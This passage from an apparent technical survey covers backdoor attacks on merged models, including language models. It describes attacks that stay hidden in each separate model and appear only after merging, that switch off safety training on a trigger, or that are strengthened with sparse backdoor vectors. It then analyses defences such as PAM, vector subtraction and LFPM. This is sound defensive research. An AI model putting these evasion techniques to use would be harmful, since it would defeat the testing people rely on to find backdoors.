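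### Harmless separately, backdoored together

In the attacks described so far, the attacker's own model responds to the trigger or, when the target is another task, has at least been trained with it. *From Purity to Peril* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) removed this requirement. Its method, MergeBackdoor, trains sets of models so that the backdoor is suppressed in each separate model but appears when they are merged. The separate models had ASRs at the level of random guessing, while the merged models reached nearly 100%.

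Wang and colleagues tested ViT image classifiers, BERT text classifiers and two language models, LLaMA2-7B-chat and Mistral-7B. They used six image datasets and six text datasets, pairing CIFAR-10 with MNIST, for example, and film reviews with news stories. Their presentation lists plain averaging, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE among the merging methods they tested. Clean accuracy was comparable to that of normally trained models, both before and after merging.

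A model that guesses at random has an ASR of about 10% with ten equally common classes and 50% with two. A clean model can have the same ASR on some test sets, so someone testing one of the separate models might see nothing unusual, even with the real trigger.

With plain averaging, this result applies directly to the linear path, because the merged model is the midpoint. The backdoor is inactive at both endpoints and active at the midpoint, so testing the endpoints does not rule out a backdoor in the models between them. As explained earlier, such a backdoor must depend on curvature under plain averaging, but not necessarily under task arithmetic.

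The backdoor also seems to be active over more than a narrow part of the path. Wang and colleagues varied the weights given to the two models and report that the ASR stayed high whenever the merged model kept its normal accuracy. The backdoor survived even when they merged the two models with additional clean ones. A user therefore can't expect to avoid the backdoor by choosing a slightly different average.

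These results come from models trained to behave this way, and they don't suggest that independent contributors would produce such a backdoor by accident. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) notes that MergeBackdoor assumes the attacker controls all the specialised models, which may be unrealistic. It asks whether a single model that appears safe could produce a backdoor when merged with models the attacker does not control. However, the original assumption is more plausible for an attacker who publishes several models under different names.

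### Merged language models

Arora and colleagues provide some evidence that dilution works in larger language models. They trained low-rank adapters for Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B and averaged six models as before. The table gives the resulting ASRs on SST-2, in percent.

| Model | Rare words | Inserted sentence | Sentence structure | Synonyms | BITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 7.0 | 3.2 | 16.4 | 20.7 | 37.8 |
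| Mistral-7B | 5.0 | 4.7 | 16.2 | 20.7 | 38.5 |

These are close to the ASRs of BERT models with no backdoor, so size alone did not make the attacks survive. But the models were still only labelling short reviews, so the results provide little evidence about backdoors that make a model write harmful instructions or a long fixed text, where the ASR depends on many successive words. Each backdoor also had a share of only 1/6, and the BERT results suggest that averages of two models would be much less predictable.

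More recent work focuses on attacks that survive merging. *RogueMerge* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces such an attack and tests it on more than 170 merged language models, using six merging algorithms. The tests cover backdoors as well as jailbreaks, hidden instructions in the input, and attempts to extract a model's confidential instructions. The paper reports that the attack consistently outperformed existing ones and remained stable across merging settings.

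Many of the newer attacks are designed to switch off a model's safety training when the trigger appears, instead of making it choose a wrong label. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) describes an attack on the safety of merged language models that needs no trigger. A model attacked this way has no backdoor in the sense used here, but it poses the same problem for anyone who tests models only before merging them.

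## Suppressing a backdoor along the whole path

A defender who controls the model at one end of a linear path can train it so that mixtures stay safe even when the backdoored model has a large weight. This can't lower the attack success rate (ASR) at α = 1, where the mixture is the backdoored model, so the aim is to keep ASR low over as much of the path as possible. By the earlier formula for the flip point, delaying the attack on an image until α = 0.9 would require the defender's model to have a margin against the attacker's class nine times as large as the backdoored model's margin for it.

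All the paths in this section are straight.

### Path-aware minimization

Ordinary fine-tuning computes each gradient at the model's current weights. Path-aware minimization (PAM), which Min and colleagues designed to purify image classifiers, computes it at a point shifted towards the backdoored model. Let θ_B be the backdoored weights and θ the current ones. Each step finds the direction to the backdoored model, moves a distance ρ along it, and applies the gradient from there to θ:

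u = (θ_B − θ) / ‖θ_B − θ‖

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ + ρu).

Here η is the learning rate and L is the loss on a batch of correctly labelled images. Some images are clean, and others carry a trigger that the BTI-DBF method reconstructed, because the defender doesn't have the real one. Once the attack stops working at θ, the ordinary gradient there provides little further correction. The backdoor is usually more active at the shifted point, so the gradient at that point can keep moving the model away from the backdoor.

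The step size ρ is a distance, so the shifted point's backdoor share on the path from θ to θ_B is ρ/‖θ_B − θ‖. With ρ = 0.5, the share is 0.25 when the two models are 2 apart and 0.1 when they are 5 apart. Early in training, when they are less than ρ apart, the shifted point lies beyond the backdoored model. Training starts at θ = θ_B, where the formula for u divides zero by zero, so any implementation must treat the first step separately.

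The next table shows how ρ affects results for the Blended attack, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. All figures are percentages. The last column gives the ASR after the brief retraining that tests how quickly a purified model relearns its backdoor.

| ρ | Clean accuracy | ASR after PAM | ASR after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.0 | 6.3 | 33.3 |
| 0.3 | 93.6 | 2.1 | 10.1 |
| 0.5 | 93.3 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
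| 0.7 | 92.1 | 0.5 | 2.6 |
| 0.9 | 92.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

A model that never had a backdoor reached 8.1% in the same test, so a ρ of 0.5 or more made the purified model at least as resistant. Larger steps also kept the ASR low over more of the path, but they lowered clean accuracy.

Min and colleagues suggest choosing ρ so that clean accuracy stays above a threshold such as 92%. This requires no triggered images, but several values can meet the threshold. On CIFAR-10, they use 0.5 for Blended and SSBA and 0.9 for BadNets and the label-consistent attack. A defender who doesn't know which attack was used couldn't copy those settings.

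The table below shows averages over attacks that each poison 5% of the training data. BTI-DBF is a useful comparison because it trains on the same kind of reconstructed triggers but without the shift.

| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy, before → after PAM | ASR after PAM | ASR after retraining: PAM | BTI-DBF | Never backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.6 → 92.7 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 92.1 | 2.7 |
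| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 94.1 → 92.4 | 1.2 | 5.0 | 89.6 | 3.8 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-161 | 89.6 → 87.8 | 1.4 | 4.5 | 68.1 | 3.1 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 78.8 → 75.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 58.6 | 0.9 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 73.1 → 68.2 | 1.6 | 7.5 | 61.2 | 1.4 |

This is a large improvement, and it holds for the CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet networks, which started from ImageNet weights. The weakest results were for SSBA, possibly because its trigger differs from image to image and is harder to reconstruct. Its ASR after retraining was 14.2% on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 and 14.3% on Tiny-ImageNet.

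Min and colleagues describe the loss of clean accuracy as around 2%. This is right for CIFAR-10, but the loss was 3.3 percentage points on CIFAR-100 and 4.9 on Tiny-ImageNet.

They also tested whether the direction of the shift matters by combining BTI-DBF with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which computes the gradient at nearby weights where the loss is especially high, whether or not those weights lie towards the backdoored model. After retraining, the ASR of these models was between 92% and 100%, so shifting towards the backdoored model seems important. But the combination also removed the backdoor less effectively before retraining, leaving an ASR of 42% for Blended, and better settings might have narrowed the gap.

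The ASR curves for PAM resemble those for exact purification and stay low until close to the backdoored end. PAM achieves this without training on the whole path, since each gradient comes from a single point. As with the other purified models, these curves are only indirect evidence about two models that different people fine-tuned.

### Adding and subtracting a backdoor

*Backdoor Vectors* treats the backdoor itself as a set of weight changes. The researchers fine-tuned a clean model θ_A and a backdoored model θ_B for the same task, starting from the same pre-trained CLIP weights, and took the difference:

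v = θ_B − θ_A.

Adding a share α of this vector to the clean model gives

θ_A + αv = (1 − α)θ_A + αθ_B,

which is the linear path between the two models. When the researchers varied the scale of v, they were therefore also measuring an ASR curve for a clean and a backdoored model fine-tuned from the same start. Clean accuracy stayed stable as the scale increased, while the ASR rose sharply. This is some of the most relevant evidence on ordinary pairs, although the paper plots the curve without giving the share at which the attack begins to work.

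The researchers then added a second backdoor vector and measured its effect on the first trigger's ASR. The ASR rose strongly when the two backdoors differed only in random seed or patch position. The effect was weaker when the backdoors had different target classes or came from different tasks.

Transfer also depended on the vector added. A BadNets vector strengthened a BadMerging attack, but not vice versa. Similarly, a vector for a trigger covering 0.5% of the image strengthened an attack with a 1% trigger much more than the reverse.

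This complicates the earlier prediction for two models with different backdoors, which assumed that neither model responds to the other's trigger. If the backdoors are related, each model may partly support the other's attack, so averaging would weaken the backdoors less. The experiment doesn't measure this directly, because adding two vectors to a clean model gives a different point from averaging two backdoored models.

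The BadMerging vectors were also fairly similar to each other. On ImageNet100, pairs had an average cosine similarity of 0.72, compared with 0.54 for ordinary task vectors and 0.47 for BadNets vectors. The researchers conclude that attacks optimised against the same pre-trained model share a common structure.

Some similarity can come from the subtraction alone, however. Suppose three task vectors have the same length and the same cosine similarity r with one another. If two backdoor vectors use the same backdoored model but different clean ones, their cosine similarity is

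(1 − r) / (2 − 2r) = 0.5,

whatever r is. A value of 0.72 is clearly higher than that, but values near 0.5 are weak evidence of a shared structure if the vectors have a model in common.

#### A stronger attack from several vectors

An attacker can use the same arithmetic. The researchers built what they call a sparse backdoor vector by adding up five backdoor vectors and keeping only the weights whose changes had the same sign in all five. In a merge of one backdoored model with nine clean ones, it raised the ASR of BadMerging from 27% to 97% on CIFAR-100 and from 84% to nearly 100% on ImageNet100. The ASR of BadNets rose from below 0.3% to 12% on CIFAR-100 and 29% on ImageNet100.

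Keeping a random selection of weights instead gave BadMerging an ASR of only 36% on CIFAR-100, which suggests that matching signs matter. The control is imperfect because changes with the same sign add up while opposite ones partly cancel, so the sparse vector also keeps larger changes. Their size could explain some of the vector's strength, as with the enlarged weight changes in LoBAM.

#### Subtracting a substitute

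If a defender knew v exactly, subtracting it from the backdoored model would give back the clean one. Usually the defender doesn't, so the researchers propose using a vector from a backdoor created for this purpose. They fine-tune a clean model and one with a white-square trigger, subtract the clean model's weights from the backdoored model's, and then subtract a multiple of that difference from the merged model. This requires the shared pre-trained weights and some training data, but no information about the attacker's trigger, target or dataset.

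The table gives results, in percent, for BadMerging in a merge of ten models fine-tuned for the same task.

| Multiple subtracted | ASR, CIFAR-100 | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-100 | ASR, ImageNet100 | Clean accuracy, ImageNet100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.3 | 89.7 | 84.0 | 85.9 |
| 0.1 | 25.6 | 89.8 | 78.8 | 85.9 |
| 0.3 | 20.7 | 89.6 | 66.8 | 85.5 |
| 0.5 | 11.1 | 89.1 | 50.7 | 85.2 |

The attack weakens with almost no loss of accuracy, but it still works on half of the ImageNet100 images. The defence nearly fails against the sparse vector. Subtracting a multiple of 0.3 lowered the ASR from 97.2% to 94.7% on CIFAR-100 and from 99.99% to 99.83% on ImageNet100. The paper reports that a multiple of 0.5 lowered the ASR on CIFAR-100 further, to 64.9%. But it gives identical figures, including standard deviations, for sparse vectors made from four and from five attacks, so one set is probably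 a copying error.

Subtracting more of the defender's vector can cancel the backdoor, but it can also damage the model's ordinary abilities. Suppose the backdoor's contribution to the merged weights and the defender's vector each have length 1, and their cosine similarity is 0.5. To cancel the backdoor along its own direction, the defender must subtract twice the vector. This also moves the weights by 2 × √(1 − 0.5²), or about 1.7, perpendicular to the backdoor's direction.

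*From Parameters to Feature Space* found this kind of damage when it tested the method on six CLIP models fine-tuned for different tasks. Subtracting twice the backdoor vector lowered the BadMerging ASR from 98% to 64%, but also lowered average clean accuracy from 64% to 43%. These results support the description of subtraction in *Backdoor Vectors* as a simple baseline for later work rather than a final solution.

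### Training a model to mix in

The method in *From Parameters to Feature Space*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, trains a new model specifically for mixing with a backdoored merged model. It is called linear feature path minimization (LFPM), and the new model is the one trained to counteract the backdoor in the linearity test described earlier. If θ_B is the backdoored merged model and θ_D is the defender's model, the repaired model is

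θ(α) = αθ_B + (1 − α)θ_D.

The paper's coefficient is the defender's share, so it equals 1 − α here. LFPM needs the merged model, the pre-trained CLIP weights and a set of labelled images (the researchers used 10,000 from ImageNet). It does not need the trigger or the identity of the malicious contributor.

#### Stage one: a stand-in for the trigger

The image encoder describes each image with 512 features. LFPM looks for a 16-dimensional part of this space, S, that is of little use for ordinary classification. Let P_S z be the part of an image's features z that lies in S, and P_T z the rest. Training chooses S to minimise

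L(h(P_T z), y) − L(h(P_S z), y),

where h turns features into class scores and y is the correct label. A low value means that the classifier does well without S and badly with S alone. The algorithm in the paper's appendix has the two terms the other way round, which would select the opposite kind of features, so it is presumably a mistake.

LFPM then learns a visual prompt, an addition to the network's input that takes the place of the unknown trigger. The prompt should change the merged model's features in S as much as possible. It should also change them in a similar way for every image, because triggered images tend to form a compact cluster. Finally, it should leave the features outside S unchanged in the pre-trained model, which serves as a clean reference.

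The paper justifies this with a lemma. If a change to the image leaves every class score unchanged, the resulting change in features must be orthogonal to all the directions the classifier uses. That fits the requirement that the prompt preserve the image's ordinary content. But such a change can't move an image into the attacker's class under the same classifier, so the lemma can't fully describe a trigger. The change could still affect a different task, such as recognising cars, whose classifier uses other directions. The case for this stage therefore depends more on experiments than on the lemma.

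#### Stage two: training on mixed features

The defender's model starts from the pre-trained weights. The researchers briefly train it to classify images correctly with and without the prompt, then merge it with the backdoored model to get a starting point. For each batch after that, they:

1. adjust the prompt slightly to make the loss as high as possible;
2. run the images through both models and mix their features in several proportions;
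3. compute the loss on the mixed features, using the correct labels;
4. update θ_D with its own gradient plus 0.1 times the gradient for θ_B, while leaving θ_B fixed.

The loss in the third step is an average over positions on the path:

(1/N) Σ_i L(h(α_i g(x; θ_B) + (1 − α_i)g(x; θ_D)), y),

where g gives the features of the prompted image x and N is the number of positions. Mixing features is much cheaper than building a new network for every α, but the two give the same result only if features mix linearly. The paper relies on the deviation bound to argue that they nearly do.

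This argument covers less of the path than the method's name suggests. The researchers trained only on α from 0 to 0.1. After training, features mixed linearly only up to about α = 0.4, but the repaired model for BadMerging is at α = 0.5, so linear mixing can't fully explain why that model is safe. Training near the defender's end may bias θ_D so strongly against the attacker's class that the effect carries over to the midpoint.

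An ablation supports the importance of the second stage. Removing both the averaging over positions and the extra gradient raised the ASR from 1.1% to 39.9%, though we can't tell which matters more because they were removed together. Removing the separation into S and the other features raised the ASR only to 3.9% but lowered clean accuracy from 58.7% to 55.2%, so the first stage mainly helps clean accuracy here.

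### Results in merged CLIP models

The main experiments use the six-model CLIP merge described earlier, in which all the models start from the same pre-trained model and the attacker targets the car task. In the adaptive attack, the attacker knows how LFPM works and makes triggered features resemble those of real target-class images, so that the two are harder to separate. The attacker also trains the backdoor to work on every mixture of clean and triggered features.

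Each cell gives average clean accuracy and then the ASR on cars, in percent.

| Defence | BadMerging | LoBAM | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6 / 98.4 | 58.4 / 86.1 | 62.7 / 99.96 |
| Backdoor vector subtraction | 42.9 / 64.2 | 38.8 / 8.6 | 44.0 / 80.1 |
| SAU | 47.0 / 63.0 | 49.2 / 7.3 | 54.9 / 99.2 |
| SAM | 40.6 / 10.0 | 53.7 / 3.2 | 41.1 / 32.3 |
| PAM | 46.7 / 4.4 | 52.2 / 3.1 | 49.1 / 18.1 |
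| LFPM | 58.7 / 0.5 | 54.5 / 3.8 | 57.1 / 2.4 |

SAU trains the model to resist small input changes that fool both the backdoored and the purified model. SAM and PAM used the prompts from LFPM's first stage, so the table compares ways of training on the same stand-in triggers. It doesn't show how PAM performs with reconstructed triggers, as Min and colleagues designed it.

LFPM is clearly the best of these methods against BadMerging and the adaptive attack. SAM and PAM had a slightly lower ASR than LFPM against LoBAM, but LFPM had slightly higher clean accuracy. These gaps in ASR are below one percentage point and may be noise, since repeating the full method against BadMerging for the ablation gave an ASR of 1.1% instead of 0.5%. For LoBAM, the researchers also used a repaired model with an α of only 0.2, so most of its weight came from the defender.

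Most of the average loss of 5 points in clean accuracy under BadMerging came from two tasks. Accuracy fell from 62.2% to 45.7% on satellite images and from 43.1% to 33.3% on traffic signs. It fell by 3 points or less on each of the other four tasks. ImageNet has few images like those in the two tasks with the largest losses, so a defender might do better with images closer to the merged model's actual uses.

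The researchers also varied the merging method, the size of the model and the tasks. All the results below are for BadMerging, in percent.

| Setting | ASR, before → after | Clean accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 96.4 → 0.9 | 58.3 → 55.6 |
| TIES | 99.7 → 1.1 | 59.4 → 56.5 |
| Larger CLIP model, ViT-L/14 | 85.0 → 0.9 | 65.0 → 61.9 |
| Attacker supplies CIFAR-10, targets cars | 94.9 → 2.4 | 71.9 → 73.3 |
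| Attacker supplies SVHN, targets CIFAR-10 | 100 → 10.4 | 82.1 → 80.7 |

The 10.4% in the last row probably isn't a failure. The individual CIFAR-10 model, which did not come from the attacker, has an ASR of 10.6% on the same test, probably because the test includes images of the target class.

LFPM takes about 19 minutes, compared with 3.7 hours for backdoor vector subtraction, but it needs roughly twice as much GPU memory.

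The most important missing experiment is to retrain LFPM's models and see whether they relearn the backdoor as quickly as many purified classifiers did. The adaptive attack tests a different threat, since it changes how the backdoor enters the merged model instead of fine-tuning the repaired model later.

### Path-ASR and what it can hide

To compare defences over the whole path, *From Parameters to Feature Space* defines Path-ASR as the area under the ASR curve:

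Path-ASR = ∫₀¹ ASR(α) dα.

It is the average ASR over all positions, so lower is better. If scores mix linearly, and the attacker's class trails by a at the defender's end and leads by b at the backdoored end, each image contributes the length of path after its flip point:

1 − a/(a + b) = b/(a + b).

For the dog picture from earlier, with margins of 4 and 10, this is 10/14, or 71%.

In the paper's plots, ASR falls quickly for SAM, PAM and LFPM as the defender's share increases. The paper reports that LFPM has the lowest Path-ASR for both BadMerging and LoBAM and all three task combinations, but gives no numerical values.

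The results at single positions don't determine the Path-ASR values. For BadMerging, the ASR is 0.5% at α = 0.5 and 98.4% at α = 1. Even if the ASR never falls as α increases, Path-ASR could be anywhere from 0.2% to 49.5%, depending on where the ASR rises in the second half of the path. LFPM's low curve for LoBAM is still informative, since a single comparison at α = 0.2 made LFPM look slightly worse than PAM.

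A low average can also hide a short stretch where the attack always works. These three invented curves all have a Path-ASR of 10%.

| ASR curve | ASR at α = 0.5 | Highest ASR | Path-ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% everywhere | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 100% above α = 0.9, otherwise 0% | 0% | 100% | 10% |
| 100% between α = 0.45 and 0.55, otherwise 0% | 100% | 100% | 10% |

Averaging the two endpoint models gives a safe model on the second curve and a fully backdoored one on the third. Linear mixing rules out the third curve, but attacks that appear only after merging can produce a similar one. If the attack works only between α = 0.52 and 0.58, testing at every multiple of 0.1 misses it and gives an estimated Path-ASR of zero instead of 6%.

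Path-ASR also depends on the distance between the defender's model, θ_D, and θ_B. Suppose the attack works only when α is above 0.6, so Path-ASR is 40%. The defender then replaces θ_D with a model twice as far from θ_B along the same straight line, and the attack fails everywhere on the added stretch. The part of the path where the attack works is the same length in weight space, but it is now only the last fifth of the path. Path-ASR has halved to 20%, even though the backdoor is no weaker at any point on the original path.

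This matters for comparing defences, because each one creates its own endpoint. LFPM's training made the path about 4.6 times as long, so a smaller Path-ASR could come partly from the greater distance. Comparisons would be much clearer if papers reported the distance between the endpoints, the highest ASR over the range of mixtures people would use, and clean accuracy at the same positions.

These curves are also weak evidence about what happens when two contributors' models are merged in the ordinary way. One end of each LFPM path is a merge of six models, and the other is a model trained to oppose that merge, starting from a mixture that already contained it. If the second model were an ordinary clean one, the attack could return at a much smaller α.
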